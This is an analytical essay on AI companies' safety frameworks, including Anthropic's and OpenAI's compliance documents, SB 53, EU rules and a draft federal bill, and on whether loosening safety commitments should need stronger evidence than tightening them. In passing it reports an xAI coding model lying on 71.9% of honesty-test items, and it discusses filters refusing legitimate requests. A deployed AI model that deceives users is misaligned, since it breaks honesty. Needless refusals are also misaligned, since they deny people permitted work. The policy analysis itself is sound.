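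OpenAI's voluntary policy and its compliance framework describe similar levels of biological risk, but OpenAI explicitly promises to halt development at the highest level only in the voluntary policy. In the compliance framework, it commits to withholding a model from deployment if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further measures reduce it enough. OpenAI could therefore delete its promise to halt development without triggering the duty to justify the change.

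The compliance framework is broader than the Preparedness Framework in one respect. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the compliance framework covers "harmful manipulation", one of the risks that the European code specifies. OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and warns that it may substantially change the relevant tier, so the law has brought the subject back but has not yet produced a firm threshold.

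OpenAI's compliance framework (FGF) also has a different process for changes. The Safety Advisory Group and several senior officers, including the general counsel and the head of security, can propose updates, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI presents material updates to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", then publishes the changes and its justifications within 30 days, but it sets no standard for those justifications. If OpenAI finds it has not followed the framework, it plans for European purposes to draw up a remedy and "update the FGF as appropriate". That wording would let OpenAI correct its conduct, but might also let it change the framework to fit what it had done.

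Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, calls Anthropic's compliance framework a weaker alternative to its voluntary policy. One of his criticisms, listed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that the framework has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how a developer manages the risks of internal use, but a developer can do this without setting itself a limit. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

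Amodei has a point that companies would probably write less ambitious policies if they could be fined for breaking any part of them. But the arrangement also lets a company keep its most demanding promises in the document it can loosen without a legal duty to explain why.

A prosecutor could still argue that SB 53 reaches the voluntary policies. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, which describes the Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy quite well. OpenAI strengthens this argument by stating that its two documents "together describe" its practices and by referring readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment. The narrower reading still seems more likely to prevail, because the law requires one framework and OpenAI has named which document that is. Under either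 reading, the ban on misleading statements covers both documents, because it applies to anything a developer publishes about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### Who would have to prove danger under federal proposals

Congress could override these state rules, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A federal statute on safety disclosures might therefore end the duty to justify changes, unless the statute imposed a similar duty.

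In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the bill as a variation on the Frontier Act, another federal proposal, and as stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts it would be better than no bill, given how much state law it would override. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that any preemption of state law should be narrow and that Anthropic would revise the language. But according to Mowshowitz, Cimino also named public disclosure of testing as an area where common federal standards make sense.

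The draft would place the burden of proof on the government. According to Cimino, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, using an independent evaluator's assessment to support the request. If the evidence were inconclusive, the developer would win. A company could loosen its safeguards on weak evidence, and the government would then need strong evidence to stop the resulting deployment.

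Calvin argues that the draft seems to set "an enormously high bar" for blocking a model. Cimino, answering similar criticism, wrote that Anthropic was trying to strike a reasonable balance. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard" to guard against abuse, but not one so strict that the government never uses the power when it is needed. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces and from chemicals, and said that Anthropic was open to further discussion. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei has since accepted that the company could have handled the draft better.

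Mowshowitz rejects the comparison because a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He also notes that under workplace safety law the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wants AI law to follow the same sequence, with the government taking a model down first and the company arguing its case afterwards. His proposal separates who wins in the end from what happens to the model in the meantime, a distinction that a single burden of proof can obscure. The government could bear the burden at trial and still keep the model offline until the court decides.

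Mowshowitz also worries that the evaluator, which the developer would choose, might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for federal legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access like that of its employees. If they could report what they saw, a government that had to prove a model dangerous would depend less on the developer's own account of it.

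## The case for demanding more evidence to loosen than to tighten

Mowshowitz wants AI companies to carry the burden of proof both in court and when they rewrite their own rules. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the report that Anthropic published in August, he accepts that a company may relax a rule if it has good evidence. He argues that if companies could never relax a rule, they could not risk writing a strict one. But he thinks the bar for a change, "especially in response to a pending event, needs to be a lot higher". He also wants companies to accept some real disadvantages from a rule even after they come to think it "dumb".

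Mowshowitz's reason is that people rationalize when they are rushing to release something. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, he expects the company to move the threshold or ignore the event some other way. He would rather the company honor the threshold anyway. But he credits Anthropic and OpenAI with good release decisions so far, and he expects them to treat an obviously risky model as dangerous even if it technically falls below the threshold.

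In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher of the watchdog group The Midas Project describes a case that fits his worry. She writes that in August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the rule did not apply to coding models. A later model lied 49% of the time. Gallagher doubts that the exemption was defensible. Even if it was, xAI announced it only when it had a model that needed it. Her broader complaint is that the law puts up "no barrier to weakening commitments when they become inconvenient".

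Others want loosened commitments restored. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause, and urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse course. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns, so the verdict is not surprising.

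Some researchers would always place the burden of proof on developers. Wasil, Clymer and Krueger (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, propose that developers show that their activities keep risk below limits set by a regulator. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) would have a company strengthen its safeguards whenever it could not persuasively show that a system's risk was low enough. Inconclusive evidence counts against the company under both proposals, but neither standard depends on whether the company is loosening or tightening its safeguards. A company that never had an adequate safeguard fails the test just as one that removed it does. Mowshowitz's claim is narrower and harder to defend, because it implies that evidence good enough to justify adopting a lenient rule at the outset might not justify switching to that rule later.

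### When a safeguard is worth keeping

A short calculation explains much of the view's appeal. Let *p* be the probability that a model needs a particular safeguard, such as a filter against biological misuse. Let *H* be the harm if the model needs the filter and lacks it, and let *K* be the cost of keeping the filter if the model doesn't need it, in blocked research, lost customers and slower releases. Going without the filter has an expected cost of *pH*, and keeping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*K*. The company should keep the filter when

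*pH* > (1 − *p*)*K*, or equivalently *p* > *K*/(*H* + *K*).

If *H* is 1,000 and *K* is 10, the threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1%. The company should therefore be about 99% sure that the model is harmless before removing the filter.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. Someone who thinks the filter hinders a lot of vaccine research might put *K* at 200. The line then rises to about 17%, and 83% confidence is enough to remove the filter. Two people who agree about every test result can therefore still disagree about whether to remove it.

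The threshold for using the filter is the same whether or not a company already has it. If *p* is 2%, a company should keep the filter, or install it if it doesn't have it. If *p* is 0.5%, no company should have it. Removing the filter only if you are 99% sure it is unnecessary is therefore the same rule as installing it if there is a 1% chance it is necessary.

The asymmetry people notice comes from how far a model is from the line. Evidence can be measured by how much more likely a test result is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe, or the other way round. With *H* at 1,000 and *K* at 10, the requirements look like this:

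| Chance that the model needs the filter | Filter now | Result that would justify a change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Off | Twice as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one |
| 2% | On | Just over twice as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one |
| 20% | On | 25 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one |

In disputes about real safeguards, *p* is often well above 1%, so loosening usually takes a lot of evidence, while a modest warning sign can justify tightening. But in the 2% case, loosening takes about as little evidence as tightening. Someone who believes only that catastrophes do far more harm than filters should want a filter on every model above the line, and so far has no reason to care whether a company is loosening or tightening.

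Whether a company is loosening or tightening a commitment matters in itself only if a company about to drop a safeguard differs in some relevant way from one that never had it. Four premises might establish a difference: the decision-makers profit from loosening, they can keep trying until noisy evidence favors it, other people have relied on the promise, and switching takes resources.

### Deciders who profit from loosening

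A developer pays the whole cost of a safeguard but bears only part of the harm from lacking it. If it bears a tenth of the harm in the example, its threshold for dropping the filter rises from about 1% to 10/(100 + 10), or about 9%. When the chance that the model is dangerous falls between those two figures, the developer gains by dropping the filter even though others are better off if it stays.

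There is good evidence that companies feel this pressure. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky saying that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting the policy. The rewrite did reduce the pressure to misjudge a model, but it did so by removing the burdensome consequence that caused it.

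The frameworks themselves give less clear evidence of this pressure. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share stayed between 67% and 78% when any one company was left out. The companies' own accounts of the changes did not clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

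The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If they count as tightenings, weakenings make up just under half of all changes. Zhu also used AI models for much of the coding. Zhu makes no claim about motive, and a company might weaken a commitment because it has learned that the commitment was badly written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' frameworks, makes the related point that outsiders cannot tell learning from weakening unless a company gives its reasons. Companies loosening commitments for profit would produce figures like Zhu's, but companies fixing clumsy early rules would produce roughly the same figures.

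When a company tightens a safety commitment at its own expense, the decision is some evidence that it has seen something worrying. Outsiders learn little from a decision to loosen, because the company would have wanted to do that anyway, so they have to rely on the supporting evidence. The profit motive, even if real, does not by itself justify a higher standard for loosening, because it applies equally to a company that declines to adopt a safeguard in the first place.

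This reasoning fails when tightening requires little sacrifice. A promise about models that don't exist yet requires almost none and can attract staff and goodwill. The reasoning also fails when the party imposing the rules is the one to worry about, in which case tightening deserves the higher bar. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers AI chips that enforce rules on their users, and suggests that the rules should only be able to become more permissive, so that users don't have to fear abusive demands in a later update.

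The fact that companies profit from loosening their commitments is at least as good a reason for independent oversight as it is for a higher bar. A company that judges its own evidence can raise the standard on paper and then decide that it has met it. Gallagher's preferred model is financial accounting, where a body independent of the companies writes the standards under a regulator's oversight.

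### Repeated attempts on noisy evidence

A company that fails to justify loosening a safeguard can run a different test or raise the proposal again next year. It needs to succeed only once, and each attempt has some chance of succeeding by luck, so with enough attempts it will probably get the safeguard loosened even if the safeguard is necessary. Requiring stronger evidence on each attempt offsets this advantage.

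The premise is sound if decision-makers see only the latest attempt. A board that sees one favorable result alongside nine unfavorable ones can weigh all ten and doesn't need a special standard for loosening. Anthropic's amendment clause requires the company to log the changes it makes, but not those it considered and rejected. Keeping a record of failed attempts would probably take less effort than demanding more evidence to loosen, and be more accurate.

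People can also try repeatedly to tighten commitments. Outside testers, safety staff and critics all look for signs of danger, and some of their alarms will be false. If every alarm can add a safeguard and only overwhelming evidence can remove one, needless safeguards will pile up. At a loss of 10 each, a hundred of them would equal the harm of 1,000 in the example. The premise therefore supports a higher bar for loosening only where most of the repeated attempts come from people who want less protection. That seems likely for company frameworks. At Anthropic, for instance, only two executives can propose an amendment.

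### Other people's reliance on the promise

Loosening differs from tightening because people make decisions based on published commitments, and withdrawing one can harm them even if the safeguard turns out to be unnecessary. A company deciding whether to adopt the safeguard for the first time has no such harm to consider.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exchange about how much people had relied on Anthropic's policy. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people concerned about safety, and promote voluntary promises at a time when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the policy had played "some role" in recruiting and that many employees had presented the commitments as more "ironclad" than they proved to be. But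 he saw the voluntary promises as a way to make regulation more likely, by showing that they could work.

Let *R* be the harm to people who relied on the promise. The company should now drop the safeguard only if *p* is below (*K* − *R*)/(*H* + *K*). In the running example, if *R* is 5, the threshold for removal falls from about 1% to 0.5%. If *R* is 10 or more, the company should never remove the safeguard, even if everyone knows it is useless. Few people would accept that conclusion. Mowshowitz writes that essentially none of Anthropic's critics, including those who accuse it of breaking a promise in 2026, think it should have kept its commitments purely because it had made them.

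Evidence of safety repairs some of the harm to people who relied on the promise, since many of them mainly wanted the safety it was meant to provide. Early notice may repair more. It lets an employee who joined because of a commitment look for another job, and a campaigner who had stopped pressing for a law start again. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing its change openly instead of quietly editing the policy just before a release. Reliance is therefore a better argument for a waiting period than for a stricter standard of proof.

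The premise that people rely on safety commitments also weakens as they learn to expect changes. Anthropic's policy always allowed for revisions, and after February 2026 fewer people will plan their careers around it. If reliance is the reason to demand more evidence for loosening, the companies that break the most promises would need the least evidence to break another, because people have the least reason to rely on them.

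### The cost of switching

Installing or removing a safeguard takes work, so suppose that either change to the filter costs 5. A company without the filter should then install it only if *p* is above 15/1,010, or about 1.5%, and a company with the filter should remove it only if *p* is below 5/1,010, or about 0.5%. Between those values, neither company should change anything.

Switching costs favor whatever is already in place, including the absence of a safeguard. Karnofsky objects to this kind of inertia in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that good policies should not be easy to change for bad reasons, but that this doesn't justify making every policy hard to change.

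Reversibility justifies a higher bar for loosening when loosening is harder to undo than tightening. The clearest case is publishing a model's weights, because a developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Weakening security against theft can also be hard to undo. Williams and Freund note Karnofsky's emphasis on how much effort Anthropic's current protections took, and a company that dismantled such protections by mistake would be exposed until it rebuilt them. By contrast, a company can usually switch a misuse filter back on quickly. Removing the filter may still be dangerous, but *H* already includes that danger.

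### Laws against backsliding

US environmental law contains a direction-dependent rule of roughly the kind Mowshowitz wants. Section 402(o) of the Clean Water Act, which Congress added in 1987, applies to permits for discharging pollutants. As set out in govinfo's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters*, it generally forbids regulators to renew or modify a permit with weaker limits than the previous permit had. It places no matching restriction on stricter limits. The main exceptions allow a weaker limit if:

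- material changes to the facility justify it;
- new information would have justified it when the regulator issued the permit, though revised regulations, guidance or test methods do not count;
- the regulator made a technical mistake or misread the law in issuing certain permits;
- events outside the permit holder's control make it necessary, and no reasonable remedy is available;
- the permit holder installed the required equipment and ran it properly but still could not meet the old limit.

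Even then, the new limit may not be weaker than current national guidelines require or cause a breach of water quality standards.

Several of these details would matter for AI. Excluding new test methods would block many of a developer's likely arguments for loosening, since they may well rest on new evaluations. The exception for mistakes, which Article 52 of the EU's AI Act lacks, lets regulators correct a limit that was wrong from the start. The exception for inability is stricter than Anthropic's promise about its Roadmap goals, because a polluter has to try the required equipment before asking for relief. But an AI company could try to pass off its rivals' refusal to slow down as an event outside its control.

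The law on appliance efficiency is stricter. The clause quoted in Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) forbids the Energy Secretary to amend a standard to let a product use more energy, with no exception for new information. Inefficient furnaces don't cause catastrophes, so a huge gap between *H* and *K* can hardly justify the rule. It makes more sense as a way to guard against officials changing their minds, or to protect manufacturers that have invested in meeting the standard.

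The absolute wording has not ended the argument. In 2025 the Energy Department claimed it could loosen standards as far as the level Congress originally set, a reading Legal Planet considers unlawful. Law360's *High Court Reopens Review Of DOE Furnace Efficiency Rules* reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court threw out a ruling that had upheld standards for furnaces and water heaters, and told the lower court to reconsider in light of the administration's plan to revise those standards. A ban with no exceptions gives officials who want a change a strong reason to reinterpret it.

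### The night before the Challenger launch

The best-known account of a burden of proof shifting comes from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The evening before the launch, Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, held a teleconference with NASA. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold would slow the rubber rings that sealed the rockets' joints, so they advised against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature in their flight experience. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F.

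NASA managers objected, and one said the recommendation appalled him. They asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, to quantify his concerns, and he could not. Thiokol's managers then talked privately for about half an hour. A senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its advice. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

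Boisjoly later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that engineers normally had to show that they had enough data to launch. That night, a colleague of his said, they had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund testified that "the roles kind of switched" and that Thiokol "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that Boisjoly could never have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them did not.

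The engineers' evidence changed little during the private discussion. Both sides agreed that the data were incomplete, so the outcome depended on which side had the burden of proof. A delay would have done much less harm than losing a crew, so under the decision rule even a small chance of failure should have been enough to stop the launch.

NASA had also been loosening its practice for months. In July 1985, after a seal failed on an earlier flight, NASA imposed a launch constraint. The booster project manager then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who reviewed Challenger's readiness did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

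The commission investigated a disaster, so its report cannot show how often cautious engineers would have delayed a safe launch. The report supports Mowshowitz most strongly on pending events, because NASA had a shuttle on the pad and one of its managers complained about having to wait until April. Lund said it took him several days to realize that the burden of proof had moved, which is a good reason to settle who has to prove what before anything is waiting to launch.

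## The case for one standard in both directions

Thiokol's engineers based their 53°F limit on past flights, but the first AI safety frameworks, written in 2023, had no comparable record behind them. They set rules for models that nobody had built, when language models, as Anthropic recalls, were essentially chat interfaces. Supporters of a single standard see no reason to protect such a rule just because it came first. They would judge any change by whether the new rule is better than the old one on current evidence, and they would ask for equally strong evidence to add protection or remove it.

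This view is compatible with a great deal of caution. Someone who holds it can want a company to be nearly certain that a model is harmless before going without a filter, whether or not the company already has one. They object only to requiring even more certainty because the filter is already in place. An old commitment is evidence of what well-informed people once thought, but anyone reviewing the evidence can take that into account. Giving the commitment extra weight because it is in force would count that evidence twice.

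The people who wrote safety commitments in 2023 had one advantage over those who revised them later, because they had no model near the danger thresholds waiting for release. How much this matters depends on the rule. A threshold for help with biological weapons rests on facts about models and laboratories, and people who have since learned more should correct it. But three more years of research do little to settle how much revenue a company should give up to avoid a given risk, and the temptation to choose a convenient answer has grown. So early promises about sacrifice may deserve some deference that early technical thresholds don't.

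### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky is the best-known defender of judging revisions purely on their merits, and he once made the case for the commitments he now wants to loosen. In *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI above 10% if developers built very advanced AI soon. He wrote that the world would pause if it were up to him, but he backed company frameworks as a compromise. He argued that people who disagreed about the danger might still agree that some conditions would justify a pause, and that they could revise those conditions later.

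A year later, Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gave the example of a model that could advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer would have to ensure that determined users could not get this advice and that terrorists were highly unlikely to steal the model's weights. If it could not do both, it should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky expected the idea to appeal to people who thought the danger remote, because they would expect it to require little beyond testing. But he called the effort "experimenting and prototyping", and warned that many of its tests and safeguards might look ill-conceived within a year or two.

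In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that many of them do. When a commenter objected that this didn't fit his 2024 paper, he replied that he had always presented commitments as a route to regulation and had generally discussed escape clauses. That is a fair account of the overall theory, since both earlier pieces say voluntary promises won't be enough, but his views on the specifics have changed a lot.

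| Subject | 2023 and 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for a pause | Agree on some now and revise them later | He has "very low confidence" that he could specify good ones for a company acting alone |
| Security for model weights | Probably useful even against threats nobody has thought of | Perhaps not the best part of security to prioritize |
| Resisting foreign intelligence services | A major goal of the commitments | Not plausible in the time available without a pause or something close to it |
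| Choosing a target | Work out what would keep the risk low | Find something ambitious but achievable |

His reasons come mostly from working on the policy inside Anthropic. The policy pushed the company toward a few measures for protecting model weights, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. He considers those limits a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic neglected many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. The safeguards for more advanced models were so demanding that the company seemed to face a choice between projects unlikely to succeed and ordinary incremental work. He also thinks that when people find a rule they are implementing unreasonable, they tend to follow its wording and forget its purpose.

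Karnofsky's first-hand account is valuable, but he has a stake in the rewrite. He pushed for it for about a year, and he is married to Anthropic's president, which he disclosed in both earlier pieces. He gives no measure of what the neglected security work would have achieved. He also credits the old policy with getting Anthropic to make its models harder to jailbreak (to trick past their restrictions) on certain dangerous topics, which required cooperation from many departments with other priorities. He doubts this would have happened without the policy, though he is unsure that it was worth all the effort.

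The more damaging reply is about what people knew at the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote under the post that he had repeatedly told Anthropic employees they could not secure model weights against state-backed hackers, and that they had dismissed him. Karnofsky concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he also thought this goal unachievable if transformative AI arrived very soon. He supported it anyway because he expected companies to push back on anything impossible and hoped that people would eventually "figure something out". He says he now understands the difficulty better, but ignorance was not the main problem with this commitment. If Anthropic had needed new reasons to drop it, as a provider does under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, it would have had trouble finding many. Habryka's reply shows that the early commitments were not all innocent mistakes.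 It doesn't show that Anthropic should have kept this one, and Habryka doesn't think it should have.

Karnofsky's point about misdirected effort is stronger. A company can replace a poor safeguard with a better one without loosening anything, as Anthropic's promise about known chemical and biological weapons allows, but only if both safeguards address the same threat. Karnofsky wants to do less about one kind of theft and more about everyday security, so somebody has to compare the two risks. A rule that demanded extra proof for the reduction while ignoring the improvement would bias the comparison.

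### Rules that can never be relaxed

A company that cannot drop a rule will hesitate to adopt it, so a barrier meant to preserve safeguards can prevent their adoption. Suppose a safeguard is worth 30 to a company if its models turn out to need it, and costs 10 a year if they don't, with even odds. If the company can drop a needless safeguard after one year, the expected value is 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 = 10, so the company adopts it. If removal takes five years, the expected value is 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 50 = −10, so the company doesn't.

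In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first design if he had expected people to treat later loosening as inherently dishonorable. This is about as direct as evidence for the deterrent effect can be, though he is judging in hindsight what he would have done in a situation he didn't face.

It is less clear that the deterrence would have been bad. Karnofsky now regrets most of the ambitious parts of the old policy. If the fear of being held to those promises had kept Anthropic from making them, the company would have started closer to the policy he prefers, and fewer people would have been misled. The main loss would have been targets that look doubtful at first but turn out to be feasible, such as protection against jailbreaks, which Karnofsky puts in that group.

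A higher bar is also different from a permanent ban. In the example, if stricter evidence requirements delayed removal from one year to two, the expected value would fall from 10 to 5, but the company would still adopt the safeguard. A company that fears getting stuck with a strict rule can also give it an expiry date or a condition for ending it, as Anthropic did with its pause on releases in November 2026. The public then knows from the start how long the promise lasts. I think these replies succeed if the bar is moderately higher, but not if it is an absolute ban like the one on weaker appliance standards.

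A rule can also become permanent because the evidence needed to relax it never arrives. Anthropic switched on stronger protections against biological misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The company says that by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Insisting on conclusive evidence of safety could therefore keep those protections in place forever.

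But the single standard often leads to the same decision here, because a large enough possible harm justifies keeping a filter that a model probably doesn't need. Supporters of a single standard can object only if the evidence shows the danger is unlikely enough to justify removing the filter, but the company still has to wait for more evidence.

A high bar for open amendments may also lead companies to loosen their rules without openly amending them. Anthropic says it could have defined its hardest safeguards so that compliance was easy, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Another company might well do this, and its framework would look unchanged. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. They were less troubled than others by the loss of Anthropic's promise to pause, partly because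 they had never expected the company to pause.

I don't think applying the higher bar to reinterpretations as well would work without outside access, because readers can compare two published texts but cannot easily see how a company applies an ambiguous one. This is a good reason not to make it much harder for a company to amend a commitment openly than to reinterpret it quietly.

### Costs that leave no record

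If a company removes a filter and someone misuses its model, there may be victims, an investigation and a lawsuit. If it keeps a useless filter, a vaccine researcher gets a refusal and moves on to something else, and nobody files an incident report if the vaccine arrives a year late. Over time, people who see only the first kind of mistake will set their rules too strictly.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes people's tendency to give less weight to a missed gain than to an equal loss. Credit card companies understood this when they lobbied to have the difference between cash and card prices called a "cash discount" instead of a "credit card surcharge". The same tendency can bias debates about safeguards, because critics usually point to missed gains, such as research that might have happened, while defenders point to losses.

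However, a safeguard that works leaves no record either, because the attack doesn't happen. Companies also notice many of the downsides of caution on their own. OpenAI knows what its new monitoring adds to its computing bill, and Anthropic hears from customers whose legitimate requests its filters block. The harms most likely to go uncounted fall on people who never complain or were never customers. Companies could capture some of these harms by measuring and publishing how often their filters refuse legitimate requests. That would improve decisions about both loosening and tightening commitments, but it gives little reason to prefer one standard of proof over another.

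### Would anyone adopt the safeguard today?

Missed gains are one source of what Bostrom and Ord call status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is already in place. They cite a study of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of reliability and price, one of them labeled as the current service. Of the customers with the more reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the less reliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

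Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test to detect status quo bias in arguments about genetically enhancing human intelligence. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would have bad consequences overall, and that decreasing it would too, they have to explain why the current level can't be improved. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. A quantity with a wide range of possible values usually has few local optima, which are points where a small step either way makes things worse, so it would be a coincidence if the current level were one of them.

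The test fits some safety commitments well. When Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, a critic might have objected to the change while also thinking that monthly tests would waste time. That critic should be able to explain why three months was about right, and so should an executive who resists every proposal to change the interval in either direction.

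One possible answer is that three months was chosen carefully. Bostrom and Ord accept a similar argument about the size of the human heart relative to the body, which evolution has probably tuned. But they accept it only where the environment and the trade-offs have stayed the same and the process had time to find the best value. A company may have chosen a safeguard's settings carefully in 2023, but models have changed so much since then that few of those settings could meet these conditions.

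Another argument for keeping the current setting is that changing it is risky. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty alone favors neither side, because the results could be better than expected as well as worse. Keeping the current setting makes sense only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains. Loosening a safeguard against catastrophe too far may do much more harm than tightening it too far. But this usually supports a stricter setting than one's best guess, and that stricter setting may not be the current one.

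They also offer a double reversal test, which helps when switching is itself disruptive. In their example, a poison in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, so people adopt a permanent enhancement that exactly cancels the damage. Years later the poison disappears. Hardly anyone would want to put it back to keep intelligence from rising, which suggests that the enhancement would have been worth having even without the poison.

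Now suppose a staff shortage would stretch a company's testing interval from three months to six, so the company buys automated tests to keep it at three. When the staff return, the company could test every six weeks. If nobody would want to go back to testing every three months, the company probably should have bought the automation even without a shortage. Slowing the tests would save some money, unlike adding poison to the water, so the answer is less obvious. But the example shows that removing status quo bias can favor tightening as easily as loosening.

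Many safeguards are either present or absent, and for these it is simpler and more useful to ask whether the company would adopt the safeguard today if it did not already have it. This differs from Bostrom and Ord's test, which is designed for a quantity with many possible values. When there are only two options, it is not surprising to already have the better one. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their test is less conclusive for large changes, and Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that it is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognize. Still, if a company would install a filter today, it has no good case for removing the one it has. If it wouldn't, it still has to consider the burden of switching and the people who relied on the filter.

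A weakness of the reversal test is that the company answers its own question. The test corrects for attachment to familiar rules, but Mowshowitz is worried about eagerness to release a model. An executive with a finished model waiting may sincerely conclude that nobody would adopt the safeguard today. The test doesn't correct for that bias, and this seems to me the best objection to the test. A company could get a more reliable answer by asking outside experts to choose between two rules without telling them which is in force.

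### What courts and nuclear regulators require

US courts require nearly the same justification from a government agency whether it adopts a rule or rescinds one. In 1981 the federal traffic safety agency rescinded a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers planned to install automatic belts in almost all new cars, and drivers could easily detach them, so the agency said it could no longer be sure the rule would do much good. The carmakers argued that courts should review the rescission as leniently as a decision not to regulate in the first place.

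The Supreme Court disagreed in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). It applied the same test to rescinding a safety standard as to issuing one. In both cases, the agency must consider the important factors and give a reasoned explanation. The agency in this case failed because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Court added that an agency can't just cite "substantial uncertainty" but must explain how the evidence leads to its decision. It said the legal presumption is against unjustified changes in current policy, not against safety regulation.

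*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) involved a tightening. After years of tolerating passing expletives on television, the Federal Communications Commission had begun to treat even a single one as potentially indecent. The Supreme Court upheld the change, holding that an agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons, but need not prove that they are better than the reasons for the old policy. The agency must give a more detailed justification if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old one.

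An AI company could adopt the *Fox* rule for its own framework. The rule's two exceptions apply in both directions, but they would cover many of the loosenings that people object to. A company that had declared a model dangerous and now wanted to treat it as safe would have to explain what was wrong with its earlier finding. A company that wanted to drop a promise it had used to recruit staff would have to address their reliance on it. The exceptions would sometimes protect lax rules too, since customers build products assuming that a model will stay available.

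The analogy's weakness is that an agency has to defend its reasons before an outside judge. A company that reviewed its own reasons under such a forgiving test would nearly always pass. The *Fox* standard is therefore not enough on its own, though having to give reasons can do some good even without a judge. Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that after Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025, people discussing a change often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. He thinks this discouraged changes that increased risk without ruling out any particular one.

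The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's backfit rule has the opposite asymmetry. Under the rule, which the commission adopted in 1988, it generally cannot impose a new requirement on an existing plant unless it shows that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that the benefit justifies the cost. The rule places no matching burden on relaxing a requirement. It protects owners who built expensive plants to an approved design, and it discourages frequent small modifications that might each do little for safety.

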